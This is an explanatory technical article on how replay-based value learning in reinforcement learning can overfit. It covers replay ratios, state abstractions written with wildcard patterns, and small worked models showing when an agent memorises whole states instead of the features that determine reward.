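# Overfitting in replay-based value learning: memorising whole states instead of the features that determine reward

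## Value learning and the reuse of stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for picking actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. It can judge its actions only by the rewards, and a reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

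One family of methods deals with the delay by learning values. The Q-function, Q(s,a), estimates the discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. Discounting makes later reward count for less by multiplying it by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent can act well by taking the action with the highest Q in its current state.

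Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard way to get such estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s'. The method builds a target from that one step:

target = r + γ max Q(s',a')

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The old estimate then moves a fraction of the way towards the target. If Q(s,a) is 4, the reward is 1, the best value in s' is 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 10, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises Q(s,a) to 4.6. Training an estimate towards a reward plus the estimated value of the next state is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Most of the target in this example comes from the learner's current estimate for s', and using such estimates as training targets is called bootstrapping.

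The simplest implementation keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state and action. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates in such a table converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition can't realistically be met in most problems of interest. In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, for example, Zhang and Sutton (2017) represented the state of the Atari game Pong by the contents of the console's memory, which is 128 integers from 0 to 255 and so has more than 10^308 possible states. Only a small fraction of these occur in play, but a table would still have to learn each one separately, and the cells for an unvisited state would keep their starting values.

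So practical systems replace the table with a function approximator, usually a neural network, which computes each state's value using adjustable weights shared by all states. An update that raises the value of one state therefore also changes the values of others, including states the agent has never seen. Generalisation depends on this sharing, but the update rule does not ensure that the values of the right states change.

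### The replay buffer

Basic Q-learning uses each step of experience once, then discards it. In *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1991) listed "experience replay" as one of three remedies for the slowness of such methods. In a longer article the following year, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) argued that using experiences only once is wasteful because some are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly to obtain. Lin proposed that the agent remember its experiences and present them to the learning algorithm again, as if they had just happened.

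A replay buffer stores transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Agents that use one now commonly repeat four operations.

1. Take an action, usually the one with the highest Q and now and then a random one, and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Store the transition in the buffer, deleting the oldest one if the buffer is full.
3. Draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer, each with equal probability.
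4. Compute the Q-learning target for every transition in the batch and adjust the network's weights by one gradient step towards those targets.

The buffer stores transitions, not value estimates. Each time the learner samples a transition, it recomputes the target from its current estimates, so the same transition can have a target of 3 early in training and 8 later.

Lin's own scheme was more selective. After each game, the agent replayed between 4 and 12 whole episodes from its latest hundred, favouring recent ones. It went through each episode backwards and skipped actions that its current policy would hardly ever choose. Lin tested the scheme on a 25-by-25 grid with food, obstacles and four pursuing enemies. Agents with replay learned markedly faster, but those without it eventually did about as well.

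Experience replay became standard with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google's DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen image by combining Q-learning with a convolutional network, a buffer of the last million transitions and uniform random sampling. A target network, which is a copy of the main network that changes more slowly, supplied the max Q(s',a') term to keep the targets steadier. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reported that switching off replay caused a severe drop in performance. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), nearly every off-policy deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from data collected by an older or different policy, still uses a buffer of the last million transitions with uniform sampling.

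One of replay's two jobs is to break up the correlation between consecutive samples. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order fits a long run of near-copies and loses what it had learned about the rest of the game. Zhang and Sutton showed the effect of replay in a small grid world. Q-learning with a table of values solved the task without a buffer, and among the agents with a buffer, the one with the smallest, 100 transitions, did best. When they replaced the table with a small neural network, the agents with no buffer and with 100 transitions learned nothing, while the agent with 10,000 learned quickly. Agents with very large buffers failed to reach the best solution, which Zhang and Sutton attributed to stale data. The benefit of replay also depends on the task. In a simulated moon-landing problem, their network came close to the best result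 without a buffer.

Stored experience also lets an agent learn more from each interaction. In one-step Q-learning, information about a reward spreads backwards slowly because each update passes value only from a state to the one before it. Repeated updates on old transitions speed this up. PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, instead gathers fresh data, makes several passes over it and then discards it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives robots, drones and wireless networks as settings where repeatedly collecting new data is expensive and reusing stored experience is worthwhile.

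### The replay ratio

How hard an agent works its stored data is a design choice. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, define the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment transition. DQN makes one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. With a buffer of a million transitions, the oldest one in store has therefore been there for 250,000 updates. (How many times the learner actually draws it depends on the batch size as well.)

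Later Atari agents used higher ratios, largely because researchers began to limit how much experience an agent could collect. The Atari 100K benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game, roughly two hours of play. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) ran their agent on this benchmark at a ratio of 8 and cited earlier work that reached 16. Because they expected overfitting at such a ratio, they added weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

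Researchers in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque at a robot's joints, mostly call the same number the update-to-data (UTD) ratio. Their agents usually have two networks, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates their value, and *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) treats the UTD ratio of each as a separate setting. Standard algorithms in this area keep the ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, according to *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), but recent ones use about 20. That is eighty times DQN's ratio, although tasks and batch sizes differ too widely for the comparison to mean much. Experiments on how such ratios affect performance have given less uniform results than the word "overfitting" suggests.

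### Overfitting, and why value learning hides it

The term "overfitting" comes from supervised learning, where a model trains on examples labelled with correct answers. A model overfits when it matches its training examples through details that do not hold in general. For example, a flexible model trained on ten house sales can reproduce all ten prices exactly by using the street numbers, but then predict the price of an eleventh house badly. The standard check is to keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error on them. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new examples from the same distribution.

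The supervised definition carries over to reinforcement learning with little change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures generalisation by the gap between training and testing performance. A small gap does not prove that an agent is good, since one that has learned nothing scores equally badly on both. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on a fixed set of game levels and were then tested on unseen levels from the same generator. Overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. These results show the effect of training on too few different levels, but they do not isolate the effect of training many times on the same transitions.

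In replay-based value learning, the usual check is harder to apply, partly because the targets change during training. Supervised labels are fixed, so a low training error at least means that the model reproduces correct answers, whereas a Q-learning target includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. For example, suppose a stored transition has reward 0 and γ = 0.9, and the current estimates are 9 for Q(s,a) and 10 for the best action in s'. The error is zero whether the next state is truly worth 10 or nothing, because it measures only whether the two estimates are consistent with each other.

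The agent also collects its own data, so unlike in supervised learning, a badly fitted Q-function changes which actions are taken and therefore what enters the buffer. This sometimes corrects the error, as when the agent overrates an action, tries it, and stores the disappointing result. But it may not try an action it underrates. The amount of stored data also grows during training. According to *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, the main danger of a high update-to-data ratio comes early in learning, when the buffer holds little data. An agent can therefore overfit severely for a while and still reach a respectable final score, and a poor score may be due as much to data the agent never gathered as to how it fitted the data it had.

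Researchers commonly test an agent in the same game or simulator it trained in, often from the same starting positions, so an agent that has memorised those situations can score very well. They could instead use separate environments, as Lin did in 1992 by training agents in 300 randomly generated environments and testing them in 50 others with learning switched off. When later researchers brought such splits back, they found gaps between training and test performance even under mild conditions. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that found overfitting when random starting states were divided into training and test groups with the same distribution and dynamics. Memorisation is not inevitable, however. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents generalised well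 once their simulated training data was diverse enough, but overfitted more when they had to learn from natural images.

Two articles published back to back in the same 1992 volume of *Machine Learning* contain different early warnings about heavy reuse of stored experience. Watkins and Dayan pointed out that an agent which reuses its stored episodes biases its learning towards the particular sample of rewards and transitions it happened to get. In the limit of endless reuse, it computes the best actions for that sample instead of for the real environment. Lin warned that a network which replays an experience too often may become "too specific to that experience" and generalise worse. In Lin's example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, but an agent that has just escaped the penalty and trains repeatedly on that one outcome ends up rating the action harmless.

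The illustration fits Watkins and Dayan's point better than Lin's own. An unlucky sample distorts a table's value estimates as badly as a network's, and the remedy is more samples of the same action in the same state. Becoming too specific is a different failure, which can occur without any randomness. For example, if states have three bits and the reward depends only on the first and last, the pattern 1#0, where # means "either value", might describe every rewarded state. An agent whose buffer contains 100 but not 110 can fit its data perfectly either by learning this pattern or by assigning the right value to 100 as a whole, including the middle bit. Both solutions have the same training error and differ only in the value they give to 110. Does a learner that repeatedly replays the same stored transitions learn the pattern or a list of states?

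## State abstractions and wildcards

An agent that has learned the pattern 1#0 treats 100 and 110 as one situation. This grouping is an example of a state abstraction, a mapping φ that assigns every full state to a group and usually puts many states in the same group. The agent then keeps one value per action for each group, Q(φ(s),a), instead of for each state. Lehnert, Littman and Frank point out in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (2020) that an update from a single transition changes the estimate for the whole group, which speeds up learning if the grouping is appropriate.

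One example is a three-by-three grid in which the agent earns a reward only by entering the right-hand column. The row makes no difference, so the nine cells reduce to three columns. An agent that uses this abstraction and learns to move right in the top row also moves right in the bottom row, even if it has never been there.

### Counting what a wildcard saves

The # symbol comes from learning classifier systems, which John Holland proposed in 1976. These programs learn rules of the form "if the state matches this pattern, take this action". According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), the first working system, built in 1978, already wrote its conditions with 0, 1 and #. Deep reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent, because a neural network receives all its inputs every time and has no place to write a #. The notation is still a useful illustration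 because it shows which features a value depends on.

If states have ten bits, the wildcard pattern 1#0####### fixes two positions and leaves eight open, so it covers 2^8 = 256 of the 1,024 states with one value. If only the first and third bits matter, three more patterns (0#0#######, 0#1####### and 1#1#######) cover the remaining states, and the agent needs four values per action instead of the 1,024 in a full table. Each additional irrelevant bit doubles the size of the table but doesn't change the number of patterns.

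Wildcard patterns can express only some abstractions. With three bits, there are eight ways to choose which positions to ignore, but 4,140 ways to sort the eight states into groups. "The first two bits are equal" needs two patterns, 00# and 11#, and a rule about whether the number of 1s is even can't use any wildcards. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) repeats an old criticism that the notation represents relations poorly, but also lists ease of analysis as one of its advantages.

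### What an agent may safely ignore

In a task with more than one step, it can be a serious mistake to call a feature irrelevant just because it has no effect on the immediate reward.

Suppose a train stands at a junction and its state has three bits. The first two give its location, with 00 for the junction, 10 for a depot with cargo and 01 for an empty depot. The third gives the position of the points, the movable rails that determine which way the train goes. At the junction the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or go, which gives no reward. Going takes the train to the cargo depot if the third bit is 1 and to the empty depot if it is 0. One more step then gives a reward of 10 at the cargo depot or 0 at the empty one.

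The third bit never affects the immediate reward of any action, but it does affect the value of going. With γ = 0.9, going is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in state 001 and 0 in state 000. Suppose an agent merges the two states into 00# because their immediate rewards match. If the points are set each way half the time, it estimates the value of going at about 4.5, so it always stops and collects 5. An agent that kept the bit would go in 001, stop in 000, and average 7. The pattern 00# is over-general, meaning that it has too many wildcards and merges states whose values differ. Past the junction the points no longer matter, so the patterns 10# and 01# are safe.

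A grouping is safe if it preserves transitions as well as rewards. For any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group, every action a and every group G, this requires

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and P(G | s₁,a) = P(G | s₂,a)

where R is the expected reward and P(G | s,a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. The next states themselves may differ, provided that their groups match. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives two names for this condition, model-irrelevance and bisimulation. States 000 and 001 fail it because going leads to different groups. A fourth bit for the colour of the train would pass, assuming that paint affects neither the rewards nor where the train goes.

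Weaker conditions for grouping states permit larger groups. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the known conditions into five kinds in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what each kind guarantees when an agent runs tabular Q-learning on the groups.

| What states in a group must share | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and transitions between groups | Yes |
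| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent explores in a fixed way |
| The best action only | Not always |

Their own example is a grid world whose state contains a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither is worth taking. An abstraction that preserves all optimal values can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on it. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour too. Finton's *When Do Differences Matter?* argues more generally that errors in the values of actions the agent would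 never choose do not affect its performance.

The last row of the table is surprising because merging two states can hurt even when they have the same best action. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy-irrelevant if some action is best whatever the variable's value, and they show how ignoring such a variable can go wrong. Their task has two steps and two actions, A and B. In the first step, A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where either action gives 3. B gives 1 and leads to a state where B gives 1 and A gives 0. The best plan is A and then B, for a total of 3. B is a best action in both second-step states, so an agent could follow this plan without telling them apart. But if an agent merges them while it is still learning, A and B appear to lead to the same state, and B gives 1 more in the first step, so the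 agent picks B and ends up with a total of 2.

Merging states can therefore cause mistakes in two ways, as Finton also observes. The merged states may need different actions, as at the railway junction. Or they may need the same action but differ in value, in which case the agent makes its mistake one step earlier, because it cannot tell that one of them is worth steering towards.

Exact equality is too strict a test for many environments, where no two situations are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study groupings of nearly equivalent states that keep the loss of reward within a bound. A harder problem is that most of the conditions in the table refer to optimal values or optimal actions, which the agent is still trying to learn. Walsh and colleagues solve some tasks first, despite the considerable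 effort, to find abstractions for later ones. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an agent be able to construct the abstraction efficiently. An agent that instead groups states by its current estimates has to treat the groups as provisional, since two states may look equal only because it has not yet learned what distinguishes them.

### The combination lock

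Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of condition matters in practice, using a simulated combination lock. The lock has three dials with positions 0 to 4, which makes 125 states, and each action turns one dial by one position. On the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right dial affects neither the reward nor the other dials, so ignoring it cuts the 125 states to 25 groups.

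Lehnert and Littman derived two abstractions from the training lock. A value-based one merged states if every action had the same optimal value in both. A reward-predictive one aimed to merge states only if any sequence of actions would produce the same expected rewards from both. They then gave each abstraction, unchanged, to a fresh Q-learning agent on two test locks, which had new winning combinations and a left dial that turned the other way. The right dial was still broken on the first test lock, but on the second the middle dial was broken and the right dial mattered. For comparison, they ran agents with no abstraction and agents with a hand-written one that ignored whichever dial was broken.

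Agents learned much faster with the hand-written abstraction than with all 125 states. The reward-predictive abstraction did almost as well on the first test lock, but on the second it was worse than no abstraction. The value-based abstraction slowed learning on both locks, and agents using it could not find an optimal policy.

Two settings of the left and middle dials, 1-3 and 2-2, show why. On the training lock, both are four turns away from 4-4, and turning either dial brings the agent one turn closer. Each of the three actions therefore has the same value in both settings, so the value-based abstraction merges them. The first test lock opens at 2-3, so the agent should turn the middle dial once from 2-2 and the left dial once from 1-3. It cannot choose correctly in both settings if they share one set of values. The reward-predictive condition separates them because three left turns followed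 by one middle turn open the training lock from 1-3 but not from 2-2. It ignores only the right dial, and ignoring that dial is still correct on the first test lock. On the second test lock, the # is on a dial that the agent needs to read.

Lehnert and Littman write that value-based representations "overfit" to one task and its best policy. This failure differs from memorising stored states. Their value-based abstraction was built from correct values for the whole training lock and would have been perfectly safe to use there. It failed only because the task changed. The experiment provides no direct evidence about replay, but it shows that an agent can have every value right and still have grouped the states in a way that is useless on other tasks.

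### Fixed and conditional relevance

The training lock has a convenient structure. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, write such a state as s = (x_rel, x_irr), with the relevant variables in one part and the irrelevant ones in the other. Two conditions define the split:

r(s,a) = r(x_rel,a)

P(s' | s,a) = P(x_rel' | x_rel,a) · P(x_irr' | x_irr,a)

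The reward and the next value of the relevant part depend only on the current relevant part and the action. The irrelevant part may change by itself or respond to the agent's actions, as long as it doesn't affect the relevant part or the reward. On the training lock, x_rel is the left and middle dials and x_irr is the right dial. In a task of this form, one fixed set of wildcards is enough, because the agent can ignore the same variables in every state without any loss.

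Ordinary networks don't get this benefit automatically. Senapati and Hanna took 12 simulated control tasks and added 40 irrelevant variables to the state, half of them random noise and half computed from the agent's actions. Three widely used algorithms did worse on average with the extra variables than without them.

In other tasks, which features matter depends on the state. The standard example is the multiplexer, a test problem for rule learners. Its input is k address bits followed by 2^k data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number, select one data bit, whose value is the correct answer. With k = 2 there are six bits and 64 possible inputs. Address 01 selects data bit 1 (counting from 0), so the answer is 1 for every input that matches 01#1## and 0 for every input that matches 01#0##. Eight such patterns, two for each address, cover all 64 inputs. No position has a # in all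 eight, so no bit can be ignored for every input. *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (Alvarez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the importance of the data bits as dependent on the address bits.

A fixed set of wildcards therefore doesn't reduce the number of patterns needed here, but conditional wildcards reduce it greatly. For the 20-bit version, *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (Bull, 2014) includes a rule that fixes the four address bits and the last data bit and leaves the other 15 positions open. Thirty-two patterns of this kind cover all 1,048,576 inputs.

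The multiplexer is a one-step problem, but relevance can be just as conditional when rewards come later. The points at the railway junction are one case. Jong and Stone studied another, a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. The state consists of the taxi's position on a five-by-five grid, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 states. Until the passenger is on board, the best action is to drive towards them, wherever they want to go. After that, the destination usually decides the route. (It affects the value all along, since some trips take longer than others, so ignoring it before the pick-up preserves only the best action.)

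Using 25 separate runs of Q-learning, Jong and Stone's method found that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi. It also produced an over-general rule that the taxi's vertical position is irrelevant when it is in the rightmost column with a passenger on board. Driving left is usually best there, but not if the passenger wants to go to the top right-hand corner. Because of such errors, and because merging states with the same best action can mislead a learner, Jong and Stone offered the abstractions to the agent as extra actions instead of imposing them. Each action followed a simplified policy for a while, and the agent learned when to use it. On larger ten-by-ten maps, agents with these actions learned much faster than agents without them.

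A neural network can represent both kinds of irrelevance. It ignores a feature everywhere if all the weights leading from that input are zero. In the multiplexer, every input matters in some states, so the network has to combine the address and data bits so that the unselected data bits make no difference. In both cases, one can test for a wildcard by changing the feature and checking whether the Q-values stay the same.

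The stored data contain no wildcards, however. A transition that starts in 100 fits all eight patterns that match the state, including 100, 1#0 and ###. A ten-bit state would match 1,024 patterns. Other stored states can rule out only the patterns that are too general.

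## How repeated updates on a few states lead to memorisation: a worked example

The states in a replay buffer limit which patterns a learner can rule out, however often it trains on them. The number of repetitions affects how closely the learner fits the targets for those states, including any errors in the targets. Both effects are simple enough to calculate in small examples.

### How often the learner draws each transition

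Suppose a full buffer holds N transitions and loses its oldest one at every step, so that each transition stays for N steps. At each step the learner makes, on average, (replay ratio × batch size) draws, and each draw has a 1 in N chance of picking any given transition. N cancels out:

expected draws per transition = replay ratio × batch size

Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, call the product of the replay ratio and the batch size the replay volume. DQN has a ratio of 0.25 and a batch size of 32, so its replay volume is 0.25 × 32 = 8, which means each transition is sampled eight times on average. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) does the same calculation and gets 80,000 samples for every 10,000 steps. Because sampling is random, about one transition in 3,000 leaves DQN's buffer without ever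 being sampled. With a ratio of 20 and a batch size of 256, each transition is sampled 5,120 times on average.

A larger buffer doesn't reduce this number, but it holds more distinct transitions at once. Fedus and colleagues suggest that this wider coverage may lower the risk of overfitting to a small subset of states and actions.

The draws are much less even while the buffer is still filling. When it holds t transitions, each draw picks a given one with probability 1/t. The transition stored at step i therefore collects (ratio × batch) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/T) draws by step T, which is approximately

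(ratio × batch) × ln(T/i)

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove bounds of this form. At T = 100,000, the logarithm is 4.6 for the transition from step 1,000 and 0.105 for the one from step 90,000, so the learner has drawn the older one about 44 times as often. Kang and colleagues ran their test agents at a ratio of 10 with batches of 256. At those settings the two transitions would have had about 11,800 and 270 draws. The average over all transitions is still ratio × batch, but the first half of the experience gets about 85% of the draws. (Researchers call overfitting to early experience the primacy bias.)

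Many agents with high replay ratios finish training while the buffer is still filling. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes an agent with a ratio of 20, batches of 256 and a buffer that holds a million transitions, but its main comparisons stop after 125,000 to 300,000 steps. The agent collects its first 5,000 transitions by acting at random, before any training. By the end of a 300,000-step run, it has drawn each of these about 21,000 times. The random start is a precaution, because in the same experiments a standard actor-critic algorithm with a ratio of 20 could easily diverge if heavy updating began with very little data. DQN takes 50,000 random steps before its first update, which *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) explains as a way to avoid overfitting to early experiences.

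The 44-fold imbalance between old and new transitions may matter less than it appears to. Korniak and colleagues point out that sampling recent transitions more often brings little benefit when the replay volume is high, because uniform sampling already includes plenty of them. At a volume of 5,120, even the transition from step 90,000 has been drawn about 540 times by step 100,000.

The number of draws is also an imperfect measure of how much the learner trains on a transition. Most implementations average the error over the batch, so one draw in a batch of 256 contributes 1/256 of a gradient step. Over its time in a full buffer, a transition therefore contributes the equivalent of a quarter of an update in DQN and 20 updates at a replay ratio of 20, whatever the batch size. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found that overfitting increased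 with the replay ratio and that smaller batches substantially reduced it on several tasks. They attribute the reduction to the learner seeing each sample fewer times, but smaller batches also make each gradient step noisier, which could have contributed.

### More updates, no more evidence

As an illustration, let every state consist of 100 random bits and let the reward equal the first bit. The other 99 bits are irrelevant, but in a small buffer some of them will match the reward by chance. With n stored states, an irrelevant bit equals the reward in all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ, and is its exact opposite in all of them with the same probability. A network can use either kind of match, because its weights can be negative. The expected number of irrelevant bits that fit the reward perfectly is therefore

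99 × 2/2ⁿ

With 6 stored states, the expected number of spurious bits that predict every stored reward is 99/32, or about 3. With 12 it is about 0.05, so the true bit will usually be the only one that fits. Replay changes neither number. A learner that has drawn 6 states 5,120 times each still has about three spurious bits that fit, and its buffer contains no data that distinguishes them from the true one. Six new states would eliminate nearly all of them, even if each were used only once.

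These figures count only rules that use a single bit. A network can also represent rules that combine bits, such as "bits 17 and 52 differ". There are 4,950 pairs of bits, and with 12 stored states about 2.4 such rules still fit perfectly, either directly or inverted. A rule that lists the stored states and their rewards always fits, as long as identical states have identical rewards.

Even when the data are enough to identify the relevant bit, a network may not rely on it. Suppose the bits and the reward take the values −1 and +1, and a linear model with one weight per bit trains on 12 states until it fits them exactly. If its weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution gives the relevant bit an average weight of 12/100 = 0.12 instead of 1 and makes up the difference with small weights on the 99 irrelevant bits. It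 predicts the correct sign of the reward for only about 64% of new states, or about 84% if the model trains on 50 states. Further training on the same states changes neither figure.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, study a related task where the target is also a single input feature. They prove that networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently from fewer examples than features if every input connects to every first-layer unit and the starting weights favour no direction. A linear network with a separate two-link chain from each input to the output does far better, and its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their inputs have a special structure and their targets are fixed, so the result does not carry over directly to Q-learning, but it suggests that the network's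 design can matter as much as the number of stored states.

### A shared weight and a private weight

A simpler model lets us calculate how much of what a learner fits will carry over to new states. Liu and Zou (2017) took this approach to replay in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*. They solved the equations for an agent that moves along a line and has a value function with only two weights, and their solutions closely matched simulations. They replaced the random draws with the average update over all stored transitions, as does the model below.

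Take n stored states that share the feature that determines reward, and consider the value of one action. The estimate for state i is

Q_i = s·w + c·v_i

All states with the relevant feature share the weight w, while v_i applies only to state i and represents the details unique to it. The constants s and c are the scales of the shared feature and the unique details, respectively. All weights start at zero, and every target is fixed at 1, without bootstrapping for now.

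In each pass, the learner adds up the squared-error gradients of all n states and takes one step with learning rate η. By symmetry, all the states have the same error e = 1 − Q. One pass therefore changes the weights by

change in w = η·n·s·e
change in v_i = η·c·e

Every stored state contributes to the change in w, but only state i contributes to the change in v_i. The weights started at zero, so w and v_i stay in the ratio ns to c throughout training. Their contributions to the estimate, s·w and c·v_i, are in the ratio ns² to c². Once the model fits the targets exactly, these contributions add up to 1, which gives

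s·w = ns² / (ns² + c²)

A new state that has the relevant feature but whose private weight is still zero gets exactly this value. The correct answer is 1.

| Stored states (n) | Prediction for a new state if c² = s² | Prediction for a new state if c² = 100s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,900 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With 20 stored states, both versions have zero training error. If the scales are equal, the model has mostly learned the pattern. If c² = 100s², it has mostly memorised the 20 states. It would need 1,900 stored states to do as well on a new state as the equal-scale version does with 20. The larger c² could come from one private detail ten times the size of the relevant feature, or from 100 private details that are each the same size as the feature. The second case resembles an image in which the relevant object covers a few pixels and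 the background fills the rest.

The same quantities determine the interference between states, measured by the inner product of their gradients. This is s² for two different states and s² + c² for a state with itself. An update on one state therefore moves another state's estimate half as far as its own when the scales are equal, but only about 1% as far when c² = 100s². Researchers have also measured this inner product in deep networks.

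The formula does not include the number of passes. More passes raise the new state's prediction towards the limit in the table and never lower it. A learner that draws some states 44 times as often as others fits those states first, but once it has fitted them all, it has the same weights as a learner that samples evenly. In this version of the model, repetition does no harm, and memorisation comes from having few states and prominent private details.

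### Noisy targets

Repetition can do harm when the targets contain errors. Suppose the target for state i is 1 + ε_i, where ε_i is noise with mean zero. The noise might come from a random reward or a random next state. Replaying the transition does not average out the noise, because the stored reward and next state are the same each time.

The states now have different errors, so it helps to split each error into the average over all n states and that state's difference from the average. Let ē be the average error and d_i the difference for state i. An update to w moves all the estimates by the same amount, so it affects only ē, while the private weights affect both parts. One pass changes them as follows:

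ē becomes (1 − η(ns² + c²))·ē
d_i becomes (1 − ηc²)·d_i

The learner therefore fits what the states have in common at a rate of ns² + c², and their individual differences at only c². With 20 states and s² = c², it learns the common part 21 times as fast. If s² and c² are both 1 and η = 0.01, 13 passes fit about 95% of the average target but only 12% of the individual noise. After 300 passes, the learner has fitted 95% of the noise as well.

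This gap makes early stopping useful, because for a while the learner has fitted most of the pattern and little of the noise. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found overfitting when they varied the number of gradient steps, and improved Q-learning by using an oracle to decide when to stop.

The gap between the two rates almost disappears when private details dominate. With c² = 100s² and 20 states, their ratio is 120 to 100. By the time the learner has fitted 95% of the average target, it has also fitted about 92% of the noise, so stopping early would barely help.

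### When fitted noise reaches other states

In the model, fitting the noise in individual states does not affect predictions for new states. The differences d_i add up to zero, so they cancel in the update to w and only the private weights fit them. If the noise in the 20 targets averages exactly zero, going from 13 to 300 passes with equal scales even improves the prediction for a new state, from 0.91 to 0.95. In practice, the average will be slightly above or below zero, and w will fit it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 20 states typically differs from zero by about 0.11. This error does affect predictions for new states, and storing more states reduces it.

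So a network can fit every noisy target exactly and still generalise well, provided it uses details that never occur again to fit the noise. The values of the stored states are still wrong, which matters if the agent returns to them. The error can reach other states in two ways.

One is through details that seem private to a stored state but also appear in others. Suppose stored state 7 shows a cloud in the background, its target is 1.5 instead of 1, and the noise in the 20 targets averages zero. The agent then meets a new state with the same cloud but without the relevant feature, so its true value is 0. The model's estimate for this state is c·v₇, which, with equal scales, is 0.11 after 13 passes and 0.52 after 300. The cloud has become a spurious feature, and most of the error comes from the passes after the 13th. The middle bit in the state 100 is such a detail, because half of all three-bit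 states share its value.

Bootstrapping is the other route by which an error stored in one state's private weight can affect the estimates for other states. With γ = 0.9, a state that leads to state 7 without an immediate reward should have a target of 0.9. If the learner has fitted state 7's noisy target of 1.5, the new target is 1.35. Suppose that 20 stored states share some other feature and all lead to state 7. Each of their targets contains the same error of 0.45, so the errors do not cancel, and the learner fits them using the weight these states share. With equal scales, a new state with that feature gets an estimate of 1.29 instead of 0.86.

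The maximum in the Q-learning target makes the problem worse. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the larger of the two estimates is 0.25 too high on average. The maximum can therefore turn noise that would otherwise cancel out into a consistent overestimate.

Bad targets can also make a learner look as if it has memorised its data when it hasn't. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) measured the TD error on transitions held out of training. In a simulated crawling task, larger batches reduced the training error, but with narrow networks they could increase the held-out error. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, but wider networks, which have more room to memorise, had lower errors on both sets.

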